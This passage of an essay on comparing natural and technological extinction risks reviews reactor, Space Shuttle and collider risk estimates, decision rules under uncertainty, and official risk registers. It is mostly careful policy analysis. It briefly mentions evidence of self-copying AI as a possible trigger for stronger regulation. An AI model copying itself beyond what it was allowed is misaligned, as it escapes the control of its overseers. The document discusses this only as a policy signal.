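After members of Congress complained that WASH-1400 gave a misleading impression of certainty, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven experts with a range of views on nuclear safety to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but concluded that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". WASH-1400's executive summary had given a factor of 5 in either direction for the probabilities. The reviewers blamed a lack of data, poor statistics and the WASH-1400 team's inability to quantify common-cause failures.

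The reviewers could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The team had probably missed some causes of accidents, which would make the estimates too low, but it had also not counted operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which would make them too high. The reviewers were harsher about the executive summary, by far the most widely read part. They said it described the report poorly and did not emphasise the uncertainties enough.

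One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could justify high confidence in a core-melt rate well below "the limit set by experience". Reactors of the type studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. With a cut-off of one in ten, the survival formula limits the rate to ln(10)/200, or 1 in 87 per reactor-year. The estimate of 1 in 20,000 was 230 times lower, a difference supported only by the model.

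In January 1979, the commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement accepting the review's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. But it still supported wider use of the method, for example to compare two designs, where many errors affect both equally and so largely cancel.

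### How the reactor estimate fared

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Rasmussen's team had correctly concluded that small coolant leaks were more dangerous than engineers had thought, and that the containment building would probably hold in the radioactive material. However, its model of a similar reactor did not include operators misreading an instrument and switching off pumps they needed. An unauthorised maintenance procedure had also caused the backup pumps to fail.

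*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate estimated in WASH-1400. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the estimated rate. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* gives a later total of more than 18,500 reactor-years, which lowers the overall rate to about three times the estimate.

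If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been only about 4%. This is fairly strong evidence that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole. But Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled designs. The United States has had one such accident, and the chance of at least one in the country's first 3,840 reactor-years was about 17% even if the team's estimate was right.

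The count is also open to dispute. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count separately. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, list published estimates of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, based on accidents worldwide. They object that these averages treat all reactors as alike and ignore the improvements that followed each accident. Even data-based estimates therefore depend on the choice of reference class.

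Recent models of American reactors put the average probability of core damage at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the same figure WASH-1400 gave in 1975. Siu and colleagues call the match largely coincidental, because WASH-1400 did not estimate core damage from earthquakes, fires and floods. If reactors have become safer since then, as Siu and colleagues argue, the match also implies that the original figure was too low for its time.

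Opinions of the study still differ. Robert Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, said four decades later that its accident frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had missed no important accident sequences. Benjamin and colleagues think causes outside the model led to both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The nuclear industry's research institute had argued, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the study was most likely quite pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than 4. The worldwide accident record up to 2014 was almost exactly at that limit.

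None of this tests the comparison with meteorites. Even if the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 Americans were 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate, there would be a 95% chance of no such accident in 50 years.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA had flown 24 Space Shuttle missions without losing a shuttle when Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

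NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 100 it would have been 39%.

This test is slightly unfair, because Feynman collected the figures after the accident, when engineers had good reason to be pessimistic. The later flights are a fairer test. NASA flew 110 more missions and lost one shuttle, Columbia. The chance of at least one loss was 67% on the engineers' figure and about 0.1% on management's. Management may also have had more than one figure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director recalled that the agency's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000. On that figure, the chance of at least one loss in the later flights was only about 1%.

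The best estimates used the record of similar machines. NASA's range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman found it unclear whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

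Engineers at the manufacturer put the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, so being an engineer did not guarantee an accurate estimate. No shuttle was lost to its main engines, but 135 flights are too few to show which of the first two estimates was better.

Managers also treated earlier successes as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on previous flights without destroying a shuttle, so officials accepted the erosion. They claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Feynman replied that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. By the survival formula, 24 safe flights could rule out only risks above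 about 1 in 10 per flight, if we reject any risk that would have given such a run less than a 10% chance.

The risk may have been that high. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at each stage. Benjamin and colleagues report that the estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, but it fell by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme. On these figures, even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was far too optimistic for the early flights.

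### Risks that nobody has thought of

Benjamin and colleagues used such histories to estimate how much of a new system's risk comes from causes its designers missed or underestimated. They compared the early risk with the part of it that designers knew about or, for reactors, with the WASH-1400 estimate.

| Technology | Early risk divided by known or predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
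| Commercial reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle, just before the Challenger flight | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |

The Soviet Union rushed the development of Molniya and Soyuz, while Delta's designers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. This suggests that models miss more of the risk when a technology is new or rushed, which is a reason to be wary of a low modelled risk for advanced AI.

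The multipliers of five and ten correct models that add up *identified* causes of failure. A credence is already supposed to allow for unidentified causes, so applying the multipliers to every estimate of AI risk would be a mistake. It would turn Ord's 1 in 10 into 50% or 100%.

Judgement can also be too pessimistic. Early reactor models relied on experts' guesses about how often faults that can start an accident would occur. According to Siu and colleagues, these guesses were higher than the rates later data showed.

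### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. They worried that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert all the matter it touched into more of itself, or a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. They also worried that empty space might collapse into a lower-energy state.

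No collider had a record long enough to rule these out. By the survival formula, even 25 years of safe operation would only bound the risk at about 9% a year. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been producing similar collisions for billions of years. If cosmic rays cause *k* times as many dangerous collisions on a planet each year as a collider does, and these collisions destroy planets at a rate of at most *r* a year, the collider's risk is at most *r*/*k* a year.

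Physicists can use for *r* Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one catastrophe in a billion years, which allows for survivorship bias. If nature produces a thousand times as many collisions as a collider, this limit implies that the collider has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth each year. Natural data therefore put an upper bound on this technological risk, but not on the risk from AI.

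This upper limit on the risk holds only if natural collisions are similar enough to those in a collider. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle may be almost at rest and stay in the Earth. A cosmic ray usually hits a stationary target, and the products keep moving, perhaps through the whole planet. For black holes, physicists addressed this difference by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such products and have survived.

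The physicist Adrian Kent raised a different objection in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004). Some physicists had derived an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance of a strangelet catastrophe, and considered it reassuring. With 6 billion people alive, however, that limit allows an expected death toll of:

6,000,000,000 / 50,000,000 = 120

Another group's most cautious limit on the risk, 1 in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. Few people would approve a physics experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent argued that to match the standards used for radiation, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 10^15 a year, even if future generations were given no weight.

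Kent objected that the physicists had called a risk limit of 1 in 50 million small without asking how small it needed to be. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous. The limit is compatible with a true risk of zero, and the physicists also had theoretical reasons to think a catastrophe impossible.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A limit as strict as Kent's raises another problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated probability is really the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. Write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound. The full probability is:

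P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment carries a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake. The overall risk then depends on how dangerous the experiment would be if they had made such a mistake.

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
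| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the first row, the overall risk is a thousand times the calculated risk. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would barely change the overall risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. In the last row, the possibility of a mistake adds nothing to the calculated risk.

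Expert calculations sometimes contain such mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little.

A second argument for safety helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. But if both arguments rely on the same theory, an error in that theory can make them both wrong.

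Natural risk estimates can be wrong in this way too. Salotti calculated a 1 in 300 million chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the overall estimate would be about 30 times higher. But the survival record limits how much such mistakes can matter for total natural risk.

AI has no such backstop, so very low estimates are sensitive to small doubts about the reasoning behind them. Thorstad put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that Thorstad's reasoning is wrong, and would in that case accept Carlsmith's 5%, should put the risk at about 0.05%, or 2,500 times Thorstad's estimate. High estimates are less sensitive to doubt. Someone who starts at 10%, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the risk is only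 0.1%, should still put it at about 7%.

Thorstad could reply that his figure already allows for his own mistakes, or that 5% is far too high a risk to assume if he is wrong. The formula cannot settle this, because someone has to judge both the chance of a mistake and the risk if there is one.

### How far the cases generalise

For reactors, the shuttle and most of the rockets, failure rates predicted from known causes were too low. But the people who made or promoted the most reassuring estimates often had a stake in the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission, which began the reactor study, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and NASA's managers wanted to keep the shuttle flying. Many AI forecasters work on preventing catastrophes, so their interests may bias them towards overestimating risk. The reactor and shuttle errors therefore don't show whether published estimates of AI risk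 are too low or too high.

These cases are not a representative sample. People remember WASH-1400 and the shuttle estimates partly because accidents followed, while accurate forecasts about machines that worked attract little attention. Benjamin and colleagues looked for programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses, which makes underestimates more likely to appear. A fair test would start from a list of risk estimates drawn up before the outcomes were known.

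None of the failures threatened human survival, and engineers could learn from each one. Benjamin and colleagues found that a new launch vehicle's total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as designers fixed what had gone wrong. Nobody could learn this way from an extinction, although smaller failures might give a warning first, as the eroded seals did before the Challenger disaster.

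## What the comparison can decide

Governments can make some choices about how much to spend on different extinction risks without knowing the ratio between them. To conclude that technological risk is greater than natural risk, they only need to believe that it exceeds the upper limit that the survival record sets on natural risk.

### Break-even probabilities

We can conclude that technological risk is greater than natural risk only if our estimate of it exceeds the ceiling on natural risk. Based on humanity's 200,000 years of survival, that ceiling is 0.69% a century on the most cautious reading, or 0.115% if we reject any rate that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long. Starting the record with the genus *Homo* lowers the second figure to 0.0115%. An estimate below the chosen ceiling doesn't settle which risk is greater, because natural risk is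 probably well below the ceiling too.

The table shows how safe someone must think AI and engineered pandemics are for their risk estimates to fall below each ceiling. For AI, it starts from the 90% chance that both sides in the XPT follow-up gave to AI outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. For pandemics, it starts from the biosecurity experts' estimate of a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, or 0.3 such epidemics a century.

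| Ceiling on natural risk | Chance that such AI causes extinction must be below | Share of such epidemics that end in extinction must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69% | 1 in 130 | 1 in 43 |
| 0.115% | 1 in 780 | 1 in 260 |
| 0.0115% | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 2,600 |

An estimate can fall below 0.69% without extreme optimism. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI does, as does the 0.1% from the sceptics in the follow-up. An estimate below 0.0115% requires much more confidence that the risk is low. James Fodor's 0.05% for AI is above that figure, the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens is just below it, and David Thorstad's 0.00002% is far below it. If AI has already raised the chance of a large human-caused epidemic to 1.5% a year, the limits in the right-hand column become five times as strict.

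### Choosing between two programmes

Even if everyone agreed on which risk was larger, a government would still have to decide what to fund, because a large risk may be hard to reduce.

We can now put figures on the earlier choice between halving natural risk and cutting technological risk by 1% for the same money. In this example, natural risk is 1 in 10,000 over the coming century, and the only technological risk is AI, at somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. Halving natural risk would remove a risk of 1 in 20,000, so cutting AI risk by 1% is better if AI risk is more than 0.5%, or 50 times natural risk.

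| Risk from AI | Risk the AI programme removes | Compared with the natural programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1/500 as much |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1/5 as much |
| 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 | the same |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 times as much |

If the risk from AI were 0.4%, it would be 40 times natural risk, but the natural programme would still be the better choice. If a more effective AI programme cut AI risk by 10%, the break-even probability would fall to 0.05%, and the AI programme would be the better choice.

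Evidence on how well programmes work is also uneven. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, note that data constrain estimates of the cost-effectiveness of asteroid programmes fairly well, but that estimates for programmes against AI, nuclear or biological risks involve far more guesswork. Supervolcanoes make up almost all of Ord's total for natural risk, yet *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, found no credible way to prevent an eruption. A programme that halved natural risk would therefore have to help people survive one, for instance by storing food. That food could also help after a nuclear war, a benefit the simple example leaves out.

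### Deciding with a range of probabilities

The range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 includes the break-even probability of 0.5%, so it doesn't show which programme to choose. The usual approach is to spread credence over the range and compare expected values. Suppose someone gives equal credence to each of the four factors of ten in the range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their average is:

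(0.1 − 0.00001) / ln(10,000) ≈ 1.09%

This average is more than twice the break-even probability, so the AI programme has the larger expected reduction in risk. But the same person should think there is a two-in-three chance that the risk from AI is below 0.5%, in which case the natural programme would have removed more risk. About 90% of the average comes from values between 1% and 10%. Lowering the top of the range from 10% to 4% reduces the average to 0.48%, which gives the natural programme the larger expected reduction.

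Someone who finds any such spread arbitrary may prefer an imprecise probability, which represents their belief by the whole range. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a cautious rule for choosing between options in this case. A person following it finds each option's lowest expected value across the probabilities in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest.

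The rule favours the natural programme when applied to the amount of risk each programme removes. That programme removes a risk of 1 in 20,000 whatever the risk from AI, while the AI programme might remove only 1 in 10 million.

The answer changes if the government applies the rule to the total remaining risk. The next table adds the two risks, ignoring their tiny overlap.

| | Total risk if AI risk is 1 in 100,000 | Total risk if AI risk is 1 in 10 |
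|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0.011% | 10.01% |
| Natural programme | 0.006% | 10.005% |
| AI programme | 0.011% | 9.91% |

The worst totals are all in the right-hand column, and the AI programme has the lowest of them.

The reversal happens because the worst case depends on what the funder worries about. If they worry that their money will achieve nothing, the worst case is that AI is almost harmless. If they worry about how much danger humanity will be left in, the worst case is that AI is very dangerous, which is when a 1% cut does the most good.

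Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person would care about how well the world goes, not about how much of the improvement was theirs. They illustrate this with two people, Bussaba and Rochana, who each bet on one of two urns. The first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, though both people think between 40% and 60% are black. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A winning bet saves 10 lives if it was on the first urn and slightly more, say 11, if it was on the second.

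If each person applies the cautious rule to the lives she saves herself, the known urn is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 lives and the unknown urn is worth 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 at worst, so both choose the known urn. Exactly one of them wins, which saves 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, but 11 lives would have been saved. Their caution about their own contributions therefore led to one fewer life saved, with no gain in safety.

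The urn example depends on one person winning whenever the other loses. AI safety funders are not in that position, because all their programmes will achieve little if AI is almost harmless. So the example shows that this kind of caution *can* defeat a shared aim, but not that it does so when funders choose between natural and technological risk. *Better difference-making views* adds that judging options by the difference one makes oneself gives special status to a default option, which is often doing nothing. Judging options this way can also discourage almost any action, because most actions might backfire.

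A public agency responsible for people's safety would more naturally judge by the total risk left. But the cautious rule then has a fault of its own, because it directs money to hazards on the grounds that little is known about them. The AI programme would be chosen even if it cut the risk by only 0.06%, because nobody could rule out a risk of 1 in 10. A campaigner could use the same reasoning for any hazard that nobody could show to be unlikely.

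The AI programme also wins only because the example assumes it works. Suppose it might instead raise the risk from AI by 0.1%, perhaps by helping companies build more capable systems. The worst total with the AI programme is then 10.02%, compared with 10.005% for the natural programme, so the natural programme wins under both ways of applying the rule.

Less extreme rules also give some weight to the best case. In one that Greaves and colleagues describe, a number α between 0 and 1 is the weight on the worst case, and the rest goes to the best case. Judged by the risk removed, the AI programme wins if:

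0.001 × (1 − α) + 0.0000001 × α > 0.00005

One method favours the AI programme when the weight α is below about 0.95. The other, which compares the total risk left, favours it when α is above about 0.05. Both methods favour it between these values, so in this example the reversal requires almost complete pessimism.

A more permissive rule excludes an option only if another is better at every probability in the range. It excludes neither programme, since the natural one is better below 0.5% and the AI one is better above it.

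All these rules need a range to start from. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests one way to describe what the evidence leaves open. In his example, one face of a die has a star, two are blank and three are hidden. The evidence guarantees only one star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

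Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers who ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. The 25% chance of extinction given by the worried group in the XPT follow-up could mean a Belief and a Plausibility of 25% each, with no ignorance, or a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. If the government treats Belief and Plausibility as limits on the probability, it can choose between the two programmes in the first case but not in the second. Lohn warns that they can't always be treated as limits, especially when experts contradict each other. But by asking the extra questions, a government would at least learn when it was relying on a number with almost no evidence behind it.

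### The value of finding out

A government that can't tell which programme is better may be able to fund research before choosing. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) develops a way to calculate what such research is worth for global catastrophic risks (GCRs), and illustrates it with asteroids and other objects that pass near the Earth. The method uses the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better a decision would be on average if the decision-maker knew the truth beforehand.

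In the two-programme example, with equal credence in each factor of ten, a government that must choose now funds the AI programme and expects to remove a risk of about 0.0109%. If it could first learn the true risk from AI, it would fund the natural programme whenever that risk was below 0.5%. The expected reduction would rise to:

0.675 × 0.005% + 0.0103% ≈ 0.0137%

The first term covers the cases in which the government would switch to the natural programme, and the second covers the rest. The improvement is about a quarter. If smaller programmes remove proportionately less risk, the government should be willing to spend up to about a fifth of its budget to get the answer.

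Uncertainty alone does not make research valuable. If the risk from AI were certain to be between 1% and 10%, the AI programme would be the better choice at every value in that range, so learning the exact figure would not change the decision.

Research on natural risk could also change the decision. With the average AI risk held at 1.09%, the natural programme is the better choice if natural risk is above about 1 in 4,600 a century. Best estimates from the survival record fall on both sides of that threshold, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 depending on the prior. More fossils would not give a firmer figure, but better geological records might help. Willis and colleagues report 47 known supereruptions and call this a minimum, because erosion and burial often destroy the traces.

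The estimate for AI rests on much less evidence and has a range a thousand times wider, so research could in principle move it most. But real research provides far less than perfect information, and even the most informative question in the XPT follow-up was expected to narrow the disagreement only slightly. Studies also take time, and forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 will see little use in a five-year project. Research on whether particular safeguards work may be more useful, because experiments can test safeguards now and the break-even probability depends directly on whether they work.

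### Who has to justify a probability

Donors can act on estimates that nobody else shares, but governments have to justify the restrictions they impose. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of AI catastrophe for public policy, particularly where the burdens are heavy and fall on some people much more than others. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using these forecasts.

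They worry about how easily expected-value calculations can justify drastic measures. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could support stopping AI development or increasing safety spending by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

Two invented policies show the difference. A security-testing rule costs companies £1 billion and prevents £1.2 billion of ordinary cybercrime. It is worth having even if AI could never cause extinction. A ban on some kinds of AI research costs £100 billion, has no other benefits and would cut extinction risk by a tenth. If the government values the loss from extinction at £100 trillion, the break-even probability is:

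£100 billion / (0.1 × £100 trillion) = 1%

On these figures, the XPT's AI experts, with a median of 3%, would support the ban, but the superforecasters, at 0.38%, would not. Someone who gave more weight to future generations would count the loss as far larger, which would lower the break-even probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want the ban. They discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but not why they might underestimate it. They defend this focus by pointing out that advocates use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom. They would want low estimates to face the same scrutiny if anyone used those to argue for restrictions.

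Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if the forecasts are as unreliable as they say. The reader accepted that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high. In the example, rejecting the ban is right only if the risk is below 1%, and the evidence that it is below 1% is no better than the evidence that it is higher.

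The reader is right that Narayanan and Kapoor are also estimating risk when they claim restrictions would increase it, and they left the argument for that claim to a later essay. Their rule about the burden of proof is easier to defend, because the harms of a ban are fairly certain and fall on people who can reasonably ask for an explanation. But the rule only determines who has to give reasons. It does not reduce the risk, and people who might die in a catastrophe could also ask why the government allowed it.

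Policies that help at every level of risk may also do too little if the risk is high. The testing rule might leave almost all of the risk in place. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should become quicker to respond to new evidence. One way for governments to do this is to agree in advance what would trigger stronger measures. One possible trigger is the evidence of self-copying AI that would make the sceptics in the XPT follow-up raise their estimate. A government could pass the ban now and bring it into force only after an independent evaluator found such evidence. This would work only if the warning came early enough and the evaluator had access to the most capable models.

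### What official assessments put into numbers

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues wrote their report for the government in response. They covered six hazards but gave likelihoods only where they thought the evidence allowed it.

| Hazard | What the RAND report quantifies | What it leaves in words |
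|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km across hits roughly every 10 million years | Large impacts could cause human extinction |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | The global effects are poorly understood |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century, from negligible to over 80% | Leaders' decisions can change the risk quickly |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Such warming could be catastrophic |
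| Pandemics | No overall probability | Natural pandemics will increase; little evidence on engineered ones |
| AI | No probability | The likelihood is "deeply uncertain" and depends on human decisions |

Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could happen, what it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. They did not centre their report on probabilities, partly because they considered the evidence too thin for several hazards and doubted that structured surveys of experts would fix this for very new risks. They also argue that the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

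Even the natural figures in the report are not extinction probabilities. One supereruption every 15,000 years is a 0.67% chance per century, which is 67 times Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from supervolcanoes. Humans have survived at least two supereruptions, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago and at Taupō in New Zealand 26,000 years ago. Estimating the chance of extinction from the frequency of eruptions requires a judgement about how likely the next one is to kill everyone.

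The report still compares natural and human-made risks in a limited way. It forecasts that the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes will stay the same or fall over the next decade and that the other four will rise, although it describes the size of the change in AI risk as uncertain. It recommends detailed plans where the evidence is adequate, and more research and adaptable strategies where it is not. This advice is sensible if governments do not treat weak evidence as a sign of low risk. Willis and colleagues warn against that mistake, which they compare to searching only under the lamppost.

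Britain uses numbers more widely, but for less extreme events. The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* in July. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, it contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, each scored from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The register gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance of happening within five years and the highest impact score. For the 2023 edition, according to *Risk assessment methodology*, departments used expert analysis as well as data and modelling to produce a percentage, which they then converted into a score.

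The register can't be used to compare extinction risks. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. The likelihood scale is also too coarse. Its lowest score covers anything below 0.2% over five years, which at a constant rate is up to 3.9% a century. Ord's 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks and the XPT experts' 3% for AI would both score 1, and Ord's 1 in 10 for AI would score only 2.

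AI has no score of its own in the register. The government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that can make emergencies more likely or more serious. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, says the usual probabilistic assessments are "less effective" for such risks. The entry on AI describes bias, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and possible help with designing bioweapons, but gives no probability for any of them. Loss of control over AI appears in a separate register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to a ministerial answer from February 2026 on the website Parallel Parliament.

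Official descriptions of the most extreme risk from AI are vague. A UK government paper on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) says there is not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, but that many experts consider one highly unlikely. Both statements would be true whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In the two-programme example, the higher figure would favour spending on reducing AI risk, and the lower one on reducing natural risk.

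The government has also tried planning without probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five possible futures. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes them as ranging from slow progress with less disruption than expected to rapid progress with strong economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". Officials can check whether a policy would work in all five without deciding how likely each one is. But if an expensive safeguard would help only in the most dangerous scenario, they still have to judge whether that scenario is likely enough to justify the cost.
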